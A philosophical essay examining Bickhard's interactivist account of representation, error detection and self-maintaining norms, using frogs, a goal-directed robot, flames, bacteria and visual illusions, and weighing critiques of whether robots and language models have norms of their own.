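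A frog that spits out a pebble might not have detected its error, since spitting could be a reflex that hard objects trigger whether or not the frog expected anything. It would be stronger evidence if the frog then snapped less readily at other pebbles but kept snapping at flies. The failed snap would then have changed what the frog did next, as Bickhard requires.

If the frog did register a failure, it would be a failure to eat rather than a failure to find a fly, since a scrap of meat on a thread would have done just as well. Bickhard accepts this and says that the frog represents "potentialities for tongue-flicking-and-eating, not flies". Flies matter in his account because they usually set up the frog's expectation, roughly that snapping here will lead to eating. That expectation is true of the meat but false of the pebble.

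This is close to the content "food", which the frog's state would have on Papineau's principle. The two accounts differ over a fake pellet that tastes and feels exactly like food and fills the frog's stomach, but contains no nourishment. On Papineau's principle, the frog's state is false, because swallowing the pellet does not help the frog survive. In his 1999 article, however, Bickhard says that an expectation fails only if the system does not enter the expected internal state. If the pellet produces every expected state, the frog has made no error. An observer could say that the frog's state means "food or perfect fake food".

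Bickhard claims that the disjunction problem does not arise for his theory, and he considers it a strength that such a representation doesn't specify exactly what it represents. The frog has no use for a distinction it can never draw. But a frog that lives on these pellets will starve, and Bickhard wants the frog's norms to be connected to its survival. In his 2009 article, he says that an animal's activity also anticipates that it will help keep the animal in existence, and by that standard snapping at a pellet is a failure.

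Bickhard can allow for this failure even though the frog doesn't detect it, because he requires only that the frog detect errors occasionally, and it may detect others, such as the one with the pebble. But the fake then counts as an error because of a fact about the frog's survival, and the frog can't check that fact any more than it can check its ancestry.

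## Bickhard's goal-directed machine: representing by anticipating outcomes

Bickhard's own example is a machine with so few parts that he can list them all, whereas nobody knows enough about a frog's nervous system to say exactly what the frog expects when it snaps. He described the machine in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, which first appeared in *CogSci News* in 1991. He calls its content "emergent" because it arises from the way the parts work together, although none of them represents anything by itself.

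One part of the machine interacts with the environment and ends in one of two internal states, A or B. The state it reaches depends on both how the machine works and its surroundings, so the two states sort environments into A-type and B-type. At this stage the machine represents nothing. It has no information about what A-type environments have in common. Few people would say that a vending machine's coin slot has beliefs about money, though it sorts coins by size in much the same way.

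Content arises when this part belongs to a larger system with a goal. The goal, which Bickhard labels G202, is a condition inside the machine that the machine's activity tends to bring about. While G202 is active, state A triggers strategy S27 and state B triggers strategy S433.

By linking A to S27, the machine in effect treats A-type environments as places where S27 will work. Bickhard calls this an *implicit predication*. It is a predication because it attributes a property to those environments, and it is implicit because no symbol or sentence in the machine states it. If the machine meets an A-type environment in which S27 doesn't work, the predication is false and the machine fails to reach its goal. That failure is a condition inside the machine, so its other parts can respond to it without anyone having to compare the machine's states with its surroundings.

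Theories based on correspondence had trouble explaining how a state could exist and yet be false. The machine avoids this trouble because what it anticipates on the basis of state A could be false, rather than A itself. An environment that produces A may not suit S27.

### Pointers instead of descriptions

Bickhard explains representation in terms of anticipating outcomes, which would be circular if anticipating an outcome already meant representing it. In *Interaction and Representation*, he tries to avoid this circularity by building anticipation out of pointers. In programming, a *pointer* stores the address of a place in memory without describing what is there. Bickhard's system has pointers to the routines that would carry out the interactions now available, and to the internal states in which those interactions may end. He calls this pointing *indication*.

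Indicating a possible interaction is different from starting it. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk could flick its tongue or jump into the water. It needs a way to keep both options available while it selects one, and Bickhard thinks the selection should generally depend on the likely outcome of each.

The outcomes have to be internal. A system would have to represent an outcome in the outside world, such as a swallowed fly, before it could anticipate it. Bickhard makes five points to show that this is not so for the system's own states:

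1. The system can point to a possible internal state without representing it.
2. It can use pointers to associate that state with the interactions that might produce it.
3. It can select an interaction by its indicated outcome, again without representing anything.
4. Whether the indication is in error depends only on whether the system enters the indicated state.
5. Either result is a fact about how the system is functioning, and can influence what it does next.

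In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard suggests that the pointer could simply lead to a memory location that contains a "1" when the system is in the indicated state.

A pointer sends the machine to a location without describing that location, just as railway points direct a train without describing the track. A critic might argue that the pointer is already a representation because programmers say that it "refers" to an address, but directing the machine to an address doesn't describe what is there. If the machine has anything that can be true or false, it is the whole arrangement, which works only if the environment responds in a certain way.

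An indication's *truth conditions* are whatever must be true of the environment for the interaction to reach the indicated state. The system presupposes these conditions but contains no list of them. Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, adds that no list could be complete, because there is no limit to what an interaction may depend on. He thinks that trying to write out this content in full produced the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI about how a program could allow for everything relevant to an action.

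### A robot on two floors

Suppose a six-legged robot carries post across rooms that are all forty strides wide. Some have tiles and others thick carpet. The robot can shuffle, sliding its feet along the floor, or it can take high steps. Its goal is to touch the far wall. Touching the wall closes a switch in its front bumper, which puts a "1" in a certain memory location.

In each doorway, the robot drags one foot a few centimetres. If the foot slides easily, the robot enters state A, which sets up a pointer to the shuffle. If it meets resistance, the robot enters state B, which sets up a pointer to the high step. Each gait also has a pointer to an outcome, a state in which the robot's stride counter has reached forty.

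In a tiled room, the foot slides easily and the robot shuffles. The counter reaches forty, the bumper touches the wall, and the "1" appears. The indication was correct, although nothing in the robot describes tiles, and it would also have been correct on polished wood.

The next room has carpet, but decorators have covered it with a plastic sheet. The foot slides easily over the plastic, so the robot enters state A again and starts to shuffle. After eleven strides the sheet bunches up under its feet. A timer runs out while the counter is still at eleven, and the robot's program registers that the indicated state has not occurred. The program switches to the high step, which carries the robot over the folds to the wall. If the designer has built in learning, the program also makes state A less likely to trigger the shuffle next time.

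The robot anticipated, roughly, that shuffling here would lead to forty strides, and that was false. No observer had to tell it that the shuffle had failed, and it didn't need to represent plastic or carpet.

The robot could also fail because one leg is slightly short, making it walk in a curve. It would then complete forty strides but end up in the middle of the room with its bumper open. The shuffle would have produced its indicated outcome without achieving the goal. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard calls this an *instrumental error*. His 1991 article had counted any failure to reach the goal as showing that the predication was false. The later distinction is an improvement, because the robot correctly predicted that it could shuffle on the floor and its only mistake was about where shuffling would take it.

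### From a toy block to the number three

The robot represents, at most, that a floor will support a certain gait. Bickhard has to explain how creatures that anticipate interactions could come to represent objects. He answers that indications can form large webs, in which one state may indicate several interactions and the outcome of one interaction may make others available.

He illustrates this with a child's toy block. The child can look at the block, turn it over, drop it, throw it or chew it, and each of these possibilities indicates that the others are available too. If she turns the block over, she can recover the earlier view by turning it back. The whole group of possibilities also survives many other changes. If she puts the block in the toy box and leaves the room, she can still get to it by coming back and opening the box. Burning or crushing the block would destroy the group.

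Bickhard proposes that, for an infant, a block is nothing more than a group of possible interactions that lead to one another and remain available after such changes. He takes the idea largely from Piaget. The infant knows nothing about wood or molecules. People use those ideas later to explain why blocks behave as they do. Adults rely on similar groups when they assume they could still get to their living rooms, even if it would take a flight, a taxi and a train.

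This explains how someone could keep representing a thing out of sight. It doesn't yet explain what makes something an object, since a room also offers views that lead to one another and remain available after the child has left. Bickhard says he is only outlining an approach, to show that objects aren't an obvious obstacle to his theory.

Numbers seem harder to explain this way, because nobody can physically handle the number three. Bickhard answers that interactions have properties of their own. If a system performs a step three times, the interaction has the property of being threefold, whatever the step acts on. A second system that interacted with the first could represent this property, and a third could represent properties of the second. This shows where a representation of three might come from, though a theory of arithmetic would need much more.

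### Which presupposition was false?

The plastic sheet stopped the robot's shuffle and left its counter below forty when the time ran out, but a weak battery, a jammed leg or a fast timer could also have left the counter below forty. Like the woman on the stairs, the robot can conclude only that something it presupposed was false. Bickhard describes the reasons for an error as "at best defeasibly discoverable", which means that any diagnosis might itself be wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists face a similar difficulty when an experiment goes wrong, because the fault may lie in the theory or in an assumption about the instruments.

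The robot could narrow down the possibilities with further tests. If the high step works in the same room, the battery and timer are probably fine, and the floor is more likely to be the problem. If neither gait works anywhere, the fault is probably in the robot. Each of these tests has its own presuppositions, but so do the tests people use.

Bickhard also describes a way to learn without diagnosing a failure. The failure could activate a second system that tries changes to the first and becomes inactive again when the interactions succeed. Such a system might make the robot drag its foot twice before choosing a gait, without identifying the sheet. But if a weak battery caused the failure, the system might wrongly abandon a gait that suited the floor.

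Even when the robot can't tell which presupposition failed, it has detected an error in exactly what it anticipated, that shuffling here would lead to forty strides. Saying that it mistook the carpet for tiles describes a more specific error, which it can't detect because it can't represent the difference between the two. To detect that error, it would need a web of indications more like the child's, in which carpet and tiles differ in many ways that it can test.

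One bad crossing refutes the claim that all A-type rooms are suitable for shuffling, but forty good crossings don't prove it, because the next room may have a plastic sheet in it.

### A sensor that reports success

Suppose the robot's bumper switch sticks in the closed position. The "1" appears while the robot is still in the doorway, and the robot stops there without delivering the post. Its owner can see that something is wrong. But the robot has entered the state its goal requires, so on Bickhard's account it has made no error.

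The perfect fake food deceived every sense the frog had. Here only one part is faulty, so the robot might use the others to discover the fault. If its bumper really were against a wall, it couldn't walk forward. A better program could use the "1" to indicate that another stride will fail. If the robot then takes a stride and the counter goes up, that indication is false, and the robot can register this.

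This also helps with the navigator's two compasses. In the improved robot, one reading leads the system to anticipate the other, so a disagreement counts as a failure by the system's own processing. The check would fail if the counter were also broken, but it doesn't have to be infallible.

The harder problem is what the "1" represents when the switch is faulty. If the switch is always closed, the "1" appears in every environment and no longer distinguishes them. Bickhard could reasonably say that the "1" has lost its content, so the robot isn't representing a wall. But suppose the switch normally works and closes once by accident when the robot jolts over a door sill. An engineer would say that the robot had wrongly registered a wall. On Bickhard's definition, the anticipation of a "1" was correct because the "1" appeared.

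To agree with the engineer, Bickhard would need a standard for what the switch ought to do, beyond the states it produces. The 1991 article doesn't provide one. In his account of living things, he tries to base such a standard on what contributes to their continued existence.

### Does a thermostat represent anything?

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it reaches 20. It has something like a goal, its output changes its later input, and a low reading makes it keep the heating on. If that is enough for representation, then the thermostat represents the world, which many people would take as a reason to reject Bickhard's account.

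Bickhard thinks a goal-directed system represents only if it chooses among its activities according to how it has sorted its environment. This condition excludes the simplest thermostats. A thermostat that only turns heating on and off has one strategy, and its sensor registers only whether it has reached its goal. It never matches a type of environment to a strategy, so it can't get the match wrong.

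But engineers can easily add what is missing. A controller could use a heat pump in mild weather and a gas boiler in frost, and switch to the boiler if the pump hasn't warmed the house within an hour. This controller is very close to the A/B machine, with mild weather in place of A and the pump in place of S27.

Bickhard might object that mild weather merely triggers the pump, whereas a system that represents must indicate an interaction before selecting it. *Interactivism* does contrast triggering with choosing among indicated possibilities, and treats the move from one to the other as a step towards more complex representation. But this objection would be awkward for him, because in his own machine state A also triggers S27 directly whenever the goal is active. If the link between A and S27 counts as an indication, so should the link between mild weather and the pump.

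Bickhard's more consistent reply is to accept the result. In the 1993 paper, he admits that very little follows from success or failure in his minimal system, which may only stop or return to its strategies. Under the heading "Trivial is Good", he treats this as an advantage, because a capacity with no trivial version would be unlikely to evolve. Even a single-celled organism could have controls this simple. On this view, the heating controller represents something, but only roughly that the pump will be enough in this weather. That is less absurd than saying it has beliefs about the house.

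Accepting the controller means adopting the *functional reading* of Bickhard's condition, on which a system passes if its own organisation anticipates outcomes, registers failures and is guided by them. The standard is then the system's own because the system applies it through its own processing, no matter who chose it. The A/B machine and the post robot pass on this reading, and the heating controller passes trivially. The reading fits the 1991 article well, since the article locates representation in how a system functions and does not address where its goals came from.

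The objection is that the householder chose 20 degrees, and the controller would pursue 35 just as readily. A cold house is a failure for the people in it, but it is hard to see why it would be one for the controller. Bickhard acknowledges in *Interactivism* that "indication" is itself a normative notion and that his theory must explain where its normativity comes from. This supports a *self-maintenance reading*, on which failures must also affect the system's continued existence.

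In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama would also require more than the controller provides. They hold that genuinely goal-directed behaviour must begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances or try other strategies, and end appropriately, for example by registering success or giving up coherently. A simple thermostat can't give up, so it will keep the heating on all winter with a window open. The post robot comes closer, because it detects that its time has run out and changes gait. But Barandiaran and Rama also connect a system's goals to how it maintains itself, and the robot's survival doesn't depend on touching the wall.

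### What the design implies for AI

If the functional reading is right, building a machine that represents mainly requires organising it in the right way. Bickhard had already called such systems easy to build in principle, and in 1993 he added that the organisation they need is no more mysterious in machines than in nervous systems. He held that a purely passive system cannot represent anything, so he concluded that AI must be a branch of robotics if it aims to create systems that know things.

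In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard argues that robot designers will end up building representation whether or not they call it that. A robot with many possible actions has to choose among them, and he thinks that in the general case it can do so only by anticipating their consequences. A simple robot could instead use a fixed table that assigns an action to each input, but the table would become unmanageable as the number of situations grew.

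It is less clear that the system needs a physical body. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard says only an embodied agent can interact with its environment. Yet his description of the A/B machine mentions no limbs or wheels. He also treats "environment" as relative to the system under discussion, so the brain's environment includes the rest of the body. By the same reasoning, a program's environment could include the files on a computer. Suppose a program edits a file, indicates the internal state it should enter when it reads the file back, and does something else if it doesn't enter that state. This program has no body in the ordinary sense, but it has every feature the A/B machine used to detect its error.

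## The candle flame and the bacterium: where Bickhard says norms come from

Suppose the post robot's owner changes one line of its program, so that the goal is a "0" from the bumper switch instead of a "1". The robot now succeeds by standing idle in the doorway and fails by touching the far wall. Its parts work as well as before, and nothing about the robot makes one goal more fitting than the other. So a designer who assigns the goal also decides which outcomes are errors, even though the robot detects them itself.

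To explain intrinsic norms, Bickhard needs a standard of success that nobody assigned. He starts with a burning candle.

### What keeps a flame going

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard asks why things last. An atom lasts because breaking it up takes a lot of energy, and it would last just as well in complete isolation. He calls this *energy-well* stability.

A flame under a glass soon goes out. It exists only while something keeps it far from *thermodynamic equilibrium*, the state in which differences in temperature and concentration have evened out and nothing further happens. Some processes depend entirely on outsiders to keep them far from equilibrium. Bickhard's example is a vat through which an experimenter pumps chemicals to see what patterns form.

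A candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, melts the wax, and vaporises it in the wick. The hot air rises, which draws in fresh oxygen and carries off waste. Bickhard calls such a process *self-maintaining* and defines function in terms of it. Something *serves a function* for a system if it contributes to the system's continued existence, as the rising air does for the flame. A draught up the stairs likewise serves a function for a house fire, even though it helps destroy the house.

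A candle flame has no other activity to switch to when the wax runs low. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium, an example he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated. If the sugar gets thinner, it stops and tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction, and then swims again. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive only in the first case, and it changes its activity accordingly. Bickhard calls this *recursive self-maintenance*, because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself. He places both the flame and the bacterium at the simple end of a scale of *autonomy*, which rises to animals that can cope with a vast range of surroundings.

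Since flames aren't alive, functions in this sense aren't confined to living things. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, treats a similar result as a weakness in theories that explain organisms' purposes by self-production. He argues that these theories also fit autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed it up. Bickhard can accept this more easily because he never claimed that only organisms have functions. But if functions are this common, serving one is little evidence of a mind. A system comes closer to having a mind when it can select among activities, as the bacterium does.

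### The lion in the corner

A stopped heart serves no function, yet there is still something it should be doing. Millikan explains this by the heart's evolutionary history, and Bickhard by what the rest of the body depends on. An animal can't distribute oxygen unless something in the heart's position pumps blood around the body. In Bickhard's terms, the other organs therefore *presuppose* that the heart will pump. For him, saying that a part *has* a function means that the rest of the system presupposes the part will serve that function.

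In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard say that the historical account mainly explains how organisms came to have their parts, and treats the organisation of the whole as a side issue. They open with Aristotle's remark that a hand separated from the body is not a true hand. By the same reasoning, a heart in a laboratory jar has no function because no living system depends on it, though on Millikan's account it still has one.

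Bickhard illustrates the difference with a thought experiment that Millikan had discussed. A lion suddenly comes into existence in a room, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. Because it has no ancestors, its heart has no function on the historical account, although it pumps blood exactly as the other lion's heart does. Bickhard concludes that functions, as the historical account defines them, make no difference to anything an animal does.

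He adds a case that must really have happened many times. When an organ first does something useful, natural selection has not yet favoured it for doing so, so on the historical account it doesn't yet have that function. But selection can favour the organ only because it is already useful. Bickhard says this early usefulness is what he means by serving a function, so the historical account relies on what it was supposed to explain.

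Millikan could reply that some real distinctions depend on history alone. A perfect forgery is physically identical to a genuine banknote, but it is still a forgery because of who printed it. This is a good answer to the charge that historical functions do nothing, but it is less convincing about the lion. If the lion's heartbeat became irregular, a vet would have every reason to call that a fault, even after finding out that the lion had no parents.

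Bickhard's definition has its own problem with accidents. Suppose a bullet lodges in an artery and stops the wound from bleeding. By his definition, the bullet serves a function because it contributes to the victim's survival. It also seems to have a function, because the rest of the body now depends on it. The historical account avoids this result because natural selection never favoured bullets. Bickhard acknowledges in a footnote that accidental contributions are a challenge, but leaves his answer to other work.

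### Why should persistence be a norm?

Even if Bickhard is right about what keeps a flame burning, its going out might be just another event. Why call it a failure?

The usual reason for doubt comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who questioned whether anyone could derive an "ought" from an "is". On the standard reconstruction of his argument, if the premises contain only factual terms, any new term in the conclusion must come from a definition. Replacing that term with its definition shows that the conclusion is factual too.

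Bickhard answers that some definitions don't allow this replacement. In the mathematician David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, words such as "point" and "line" get their meaning from the relations that the axioms state between them, and no phrase can replace either word. Bickhard calls this *implicit definition*. He considers an objection from Beth's theorem, a result in logic by which implicit and explicit definitions are equally powerful. He replies that the theorem doesn't hold for every kind of logic, and that even where it does, the two kinds of definition are equivalent only in that they pick out the same things.

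Bickhard uses this only to show that Hume's argument doesn't rule out deriving norms from facts. It may show that, but it doesn't supply a norm. Hilbert assumed his axioms rather than deriving them from facts of another kind. An axiom linking persistence with success would also be an assumption, and anyone who doubted that persistence was a norm would reject it.

Bickhard's positive argument is about asymmetry. Success is better than failure, not just different from it. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) says that physics offers few distinctions asymmetric enough to explain this, but he finds one in thermodynamics. An atom continues to exist when left alone, while a process like a flame stops existing unless something maintains it. He claims that when a system needs maintaining, some events help maintain it and others don't, and that this difference affects what happens next. He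 doesn't claim that stability is good in itself.

One objection is that going out also has conditions. A flame goes out only if it runs short of wax or air, so a shortage of wax could equally be said to serve the function of putting it out. The best answer available to Bickhard is that a flame exists to be assessed only while the conditions for burning hold. That makes persistence a less arbitrary reference point than extinction, and no observer had to choose it. It doesn't follow that going out is bad for the flame, which has no interests. But a norm in the philosophical sense is only a standard of success or failure, and persistence is at least a candidate for a standard that nobody assigned.

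Defining function by persistence works badly for some organisms, however. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. Spawning doesn't keep the fish in existence, so by Bickhard's definition it has no function for the fish, even though much of the salmon's body and behaviour prepares it to spawn. He could say that the persisting system is the whole line of salmon. But then a fish's functions would depend on its ancestors and descendants, which brings back much of the historical account he rejects.

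### From survival to truth

Bickhard gets from a norm of survival to a norm of truth by applying presupposition to an organism's surroundings as well as its body. Pumping helps an animal only if there is blood to pump, and swimming forward helps the bacterium only if there is food ahead. By swimming, the bacterium presupposes that there is, although nothing inside it describes food. This presupposition may or may not hold, and Bickhard takes that to be the simplest form of truth and falsity. The A/B machine also attributed a property to its surroundings by acting in them, but its designer had chosen its goal, whereas the bacterium's standard comes from the way it stays alive.

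But what helps an animal survive can differ from what is true. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle may outlive one that waits to see whether there is a fox, even though most of its alarms are false.

Bickhard's 2016 article suggests a reply. An agent wastes effort if it tries something it can't do where it is, such as getting a beer from the fridge when it is in the middle of a forest. On this view, survival explains why an agent needs accurate indications, but an indication is accurate if the interaction would turn out as indicated, whether or not that would help the agent survive. The rabbit may indicate only that running leads to cover, which is true whether or not there is a fox.

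This separates truth from usefulness, but it weakens the link between truth and survival. The post robot's indication that shuffling would lead to forty strides was false in just the same way, although the robot's existence didn't depend on it. To deny that the robot was wrong by a standard of its own, Bickhard has to argue that an indication counts as a system's own only if the system maintains itself, because how the indication failed doesn't support that denial.

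### Can a bacterium be wrong without detecting it?

Suppose a chemical triggers the bacterium's sugar detectors but provides no nourishment. The bacterium swims towards it without tumbling because the signal keeps getting stronger. This case resembles the frog's perfect fake food, though Bickhard's 2009 discussion doesn't include one like it. Swimming towards the chemical is false by the standard of self-maintenance, but the bacterium is prepared for everything that happens.

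Bickhard doesn't distinguish being false from being found false. He writes that anticipations which don't proceed as anticipated are "false and falsified for the organism". With the fake sugar, the swim is false but not falsified, so by his own definitions the bacterium can be wrong without detecting the error.

Bickhard can allow this if the bacterium detects some of its other errors, but it isn't clear that it detects any. It tumbles when the sugar gets thinner. If swimming involves anticipating more sugar, the bacterium has registered a mismatch and acted on it. But thinning sugar might simply trigger tumbling, without any anticipation. Bickhard describes the bacterium's activities as triggered, and introduces separate indications only for more complex animals such as frogs. Yet he says that triggered activities can also be true or false. If the bacterium never detects that one of them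 is false, it has states that can be true or false but can't detect its own errors, which his condition rules out.

Bickhard could avoid the contradiction by treating the bacterium's swim like the sheep's grazing on the poisonous plant, as a failure to stay alive but not a false representation. Self-maintenance would then be enough for having norms, and error detection would be necessary only for representing the world. This seems to be the most defensible version of his view, but he could no longer argue that an error the system can't detect must exist only for an observer, since the bacterium may starve whether or not anyone is watching.

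### Do AI systems lack norms of this kind?

Some critics of AI use similar ideas to deny that current systems have norms. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) work within *enactivism*, a family of theories that trace minds to the self-sustaining activity of living things. They judge language models by three conditions for agency, which they illustrate with the same sugar-seeking bacterium.

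| Condition | Bacterium | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Individuality*: the system produces or sustains itself | Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them | People and other machines build it and keep it running |
| *Normativity*: its own existence determines what is good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it and poisons damage it | Engineers choose its goals, and it doesn't decay if it performs badly |
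| *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of what it does | It regulates its own contact with its surroundings | It responds to prompts, although added software can give it more initiative |

They conclude that ChatGPT fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the third. They say that human purposes structure its output, because it learned from texts people wrote for their own purposes, but that ChatGPT has no purpose of its own. They also grant that a theorist who defines minds by how they process information could comfortably call it an agent. Their conclusion therefore depends on accepting that agents must sustain themselves.

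Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models lack norms of their own, partly because a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it, even though it can often find them when asked. This evidence is weak, because engineers can automate the prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that such reviews are now often built into "reasoning" models. Their argument about where the standard for judging mistakes comes from doesn't depend on this evidence, and an automatic review doesn't refute it.

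Barandiaran and Almendros face a more serious difficulty because they concede that not all norms come from metabolism. A person's habits can also form a network that sustains itself, because acting on a habit strengthens it, and this network can have norms of its own. A philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly is trying to go on being a philosopher, not just to stay alive. But if habits can provide norms, a program might acquire norms by forming habits. Suppose a software agent kept notes on how it worked, acted on them, and revised them in ways that made it more likely to keep working that way. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that today's language models are nothing like this, since processing a text doesn't change the model itself. That is a good reply about a model with fixed weights, but it doesn't show that software could never have such habits.

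Bickhard agrees with enactivists that minds originate in self-maintenance, but he would question two of their basic claims. Enactivists often say that norms arise because living systems are *precarious*, meaning that their processes would run down without one another. Bickhard objects that "precarious" is already a normative word, and that enactivists don't explain where this normativity comes from. He also doubts that every living system forms a distinct individual. In a field of crabgrass that spreads by runners, some alive and some decaying, there may be no fact about how many individuals there are. If so, a system could have norms without clearly being an individual.

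### Tin-can robots

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that adding a body doesn't solve the problem. Their main subject is consciousness, but they think it requires norms of the kind Bickhard describes. They call a machine a *tin-can robot* if engineers have merely connected its sensors, motors and controller. An organism has to keep itself alive, so its hunger and pain make its situation matter to it. A tin-can robot has no such stake, however many sensors it has and however well it adapts. They use Bickhard's account of norms against robots, the machines he had thought best suited to representing the world.

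One of their arguments is that what a device computes depends on how an observer interprets it. For example, an electronic gate with two inputs might output 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or". But changing the labels doesn't change what the device does. The post robot will still switch to the high step when its counter stays at eleven, whatever its owner calls the voltages. So the argument doesn't show that the robot's response to a mismatch exists only for an observer. It leaves open whether the mismatch is a failure for the robot, which depends on where its goal comes from.

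Bishop and Nasuto also cite an experiment in which Nasuto and other researchers grew a network of rat brain cells on an array of electrodes and connected it to a small wheeled robot. The cells received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. The researchers found no sign of independent agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto infer that living tissue isn't enough and that the whole system needs a metabolism of its own. The result counts against the idea that brain cells have norms in any setting. But it can't show that the lack of a metabolism was responsible, because the cells had also lost the organisation of a whole rat brain, and someone who cares only about functional organisation would expect that loss to matter just as much.

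They anticipate the objection that "life" brings in norms without explaining them, and answer that metabolic closure, in which a system's reactions produce and maintain one another, is a physical property scientists can investigate. That makes closure a respectable scientific concept, but it doesn't explain why closure is normative, any more than measuring a flame's temperature explains why the flame ought to burn.

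Their strongest requirement is that a system's own activity must produce its parts. Bickhard is more permissive. In his 2016 article, he says that self-maintenance means maintaining the conditions on which the system's existence depends, and has nothing directly to do with producing components. Even so, a robot that looked for a socket whenever its battery ran low would probably not have norms of its own, because its body would survive a flat battery. It could sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when someone charged it, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy dies. The robot's body is closer to Bickhard's atom than to his flame, and so is a language model stored on a disk.

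A running program, by contrast, stops as soon as the electricity does. But if it only uses power that people supply, it is like the chemicals in the vat, which stay far from equilibrium because someone runs the pumps. To be self-maintaining in Bickhard's sense, it would have to help keep the power on. To be recursively self-maintaining, it would also have to change how it did so when conditions changed. This definition doesn't rule out software that does both. Bishop and Nasuto would still object that such software didn't produce its own parts, but they too leave open the possibility of an artificial system with the right physical organisation.

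### Two readings and four questions

On the functional reading of Bickhard's condition, only a system's organisation counts, wherever its goals came from. The self-maintenance reading, which fits the 2009 and 2016 articles, also requires that the system's failures matter to its continued existence.

Requiring every failure to matter in that way would be too strict. A woman who writes the wrong word in a crossword has made a mistake of her own, though it won't shorten her life. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the system as a whole. She stays alive partly by anticipating correctly, and she uses the same abilities on the crossword.

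The four questions summarize the condition and are not Bickhard's own list, but his account of norms makes them more exact. To anticipate an outcome, a system must be prepared for one result rather than another, not merely react to whatever comes. To register a mismatch, its own processing must differ, at least sometimes, when that result fails to occur. The mismatch guides the system if the system changes its activity because of the failure. Whether the standard is the system's own depends on the reading. On the functional reading, the system need only apply the standard itself, while on the self-maintenance reading, the standard must also come from what the system needs to continue existing.

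The post robot clearly anticipates an outcome, registers a mismatch and acts on it, but it has a standard of its own only on the functional reading. The bacterium has a standard of its own on either reading, but it is doubtful that it anticipates anything.

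## Visual illusions: whether representation needs error detection at all

Few people were sure that bacteria represent anything, so Bickhard loses little by denying it. Human vision is a harder case for him. The Müller-Lyer illusion, published in 1889, consists of two horizontal lines of equal length. One has an arrowhead at each end, with fins that slant back over the line, while the other has fins that slant outwards. Most people see the line with outward fins as longer.

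A woman who measures both lines and gets eight centimetres each time will believe they are equal, but the second will still look longer, however often she looks again and however much she knows about the illusion. Her visual system seems to misrepresent the lines without ever detecting the error. If so, there can be representation without error detection, and Bickhard's condition is false.

Psychologists call a process *encapsulated* if it operates independently of what the person believes. Kanizsa figures provide some evidence that part of vision is encapsulated. In these figures, discs with wedges cut out make people see a sharp-edged shape where the page is blank. In the experiments in *Is interpolation cognitively encapsulated?*, people could discriminate such shapes better by deliberately grouping the fragments, but they couldn't easily use a strategy to get rid of the illusory filling-in.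 This suggests that belief doesn't correct this part of vision, though vision may still have checks of its own.

### The argument from illusions

In *Error detection is not necessary for representation* (*Mind & Language*, published online February 2026), Ori Hacohen and Kenneth Aizawa reject the condition that something is a representation for a system only if the system can detect errors in that thing's "tokenings", meaning the particular occasions on which it occurs. They argue that the condition is too strong, because theories that accept it can't accommodate the representations that scientists propose to explain visual illusions.

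People may have such representations without being aware of them. One example comes from the psychologist Richard Gregory's explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which many vision scientists dispute. A line with outward fins resembles the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, while a line with ordinary arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building. Gregory proposed that the visual system responds to these distance cues by enlarging the line they suggest is further away. This is usually right, since distant things make smaller images in the eye. But the viewer sees both lines on flat paper, neither further away than the other, so if her visual system does contain a false representation of distance, she can't discover the error by looking harder.

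Bickhard could say that this hidden state is not a representation because, although it has a function, like the activity that a poison molecule sets off in the cell, it represents nothing for the viewer. This would be consistent with what he says about the senses generally. It would also imply that vision scientists misuse one of their basic terms.

How much that matters depends on what the term "representation" is for. In *What Are Neural Representations?* (2022), Hacohen tries to capture the notion that neuroscientists use. On his account, to represent something is to have the function of tracking it, and a state's function depends on the explanatory context. Bickhard would reply that such a function exists for the scientists doing the explaining. If so, a state could be a representation in Hacohen's sense without being one in Bickhard's, and the hidden state wouldn't refute either account.

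### What Bickhard could say about the lines

The apparent length of the lines is harder to dismiss, because the viewer is aware of it and can act on it. But a detectable error might still go undetected for a lifetime, so Bickhard could say that the viewer's error about the lines is detectable in principle.

Almost any error is detectable in principle. A stopped clock could detect its error if someone fitted it with a radio receiver. For the condition to exclude anything, it has to concern abilities that a system has now. The visual system by itself doesn't seem able to detect the error in an illusion, because a second look only repeats it.

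The person can discover that she misperceives the lines by using a ruler, so the error is detectable if the system in question is the whole person. Bickhard's theory doesn't force him to choose the visual system instead. The staircase example also involved different parts of one person, since one part of the woman supplied the expectation and her foot met the empty air.

But this makes much depend on where a system ends. If a woman can detect errors on behalf of her visual system, perhaps an engineer can do the same for a network. Bickhard wants to say that the network's errors exist only for the engineer, so he needs a reason to treat the woman and her visual system as one system, and the engineer and the network as two. The self-maintenance reading supplies one, because her vision helps keep her alive and the rest of her body keeps her vision working. Anyone who prefers the functional reading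 needs a different reason, perhaps based on how directly the failures of one part guide the other.

Some animals can't measure anything. If a hen saw the lines as people do, Bickhard's condition would apparently imply that the woman misrepresents them but the hen doesn't. Yet the hen can discover other mistakes, such as stretching for a grain that is out of reach. Bickhard could apply the condition to a whole system rather than to each of its states, so that a creature able to detect some of its errors could also make errors it can't detect.

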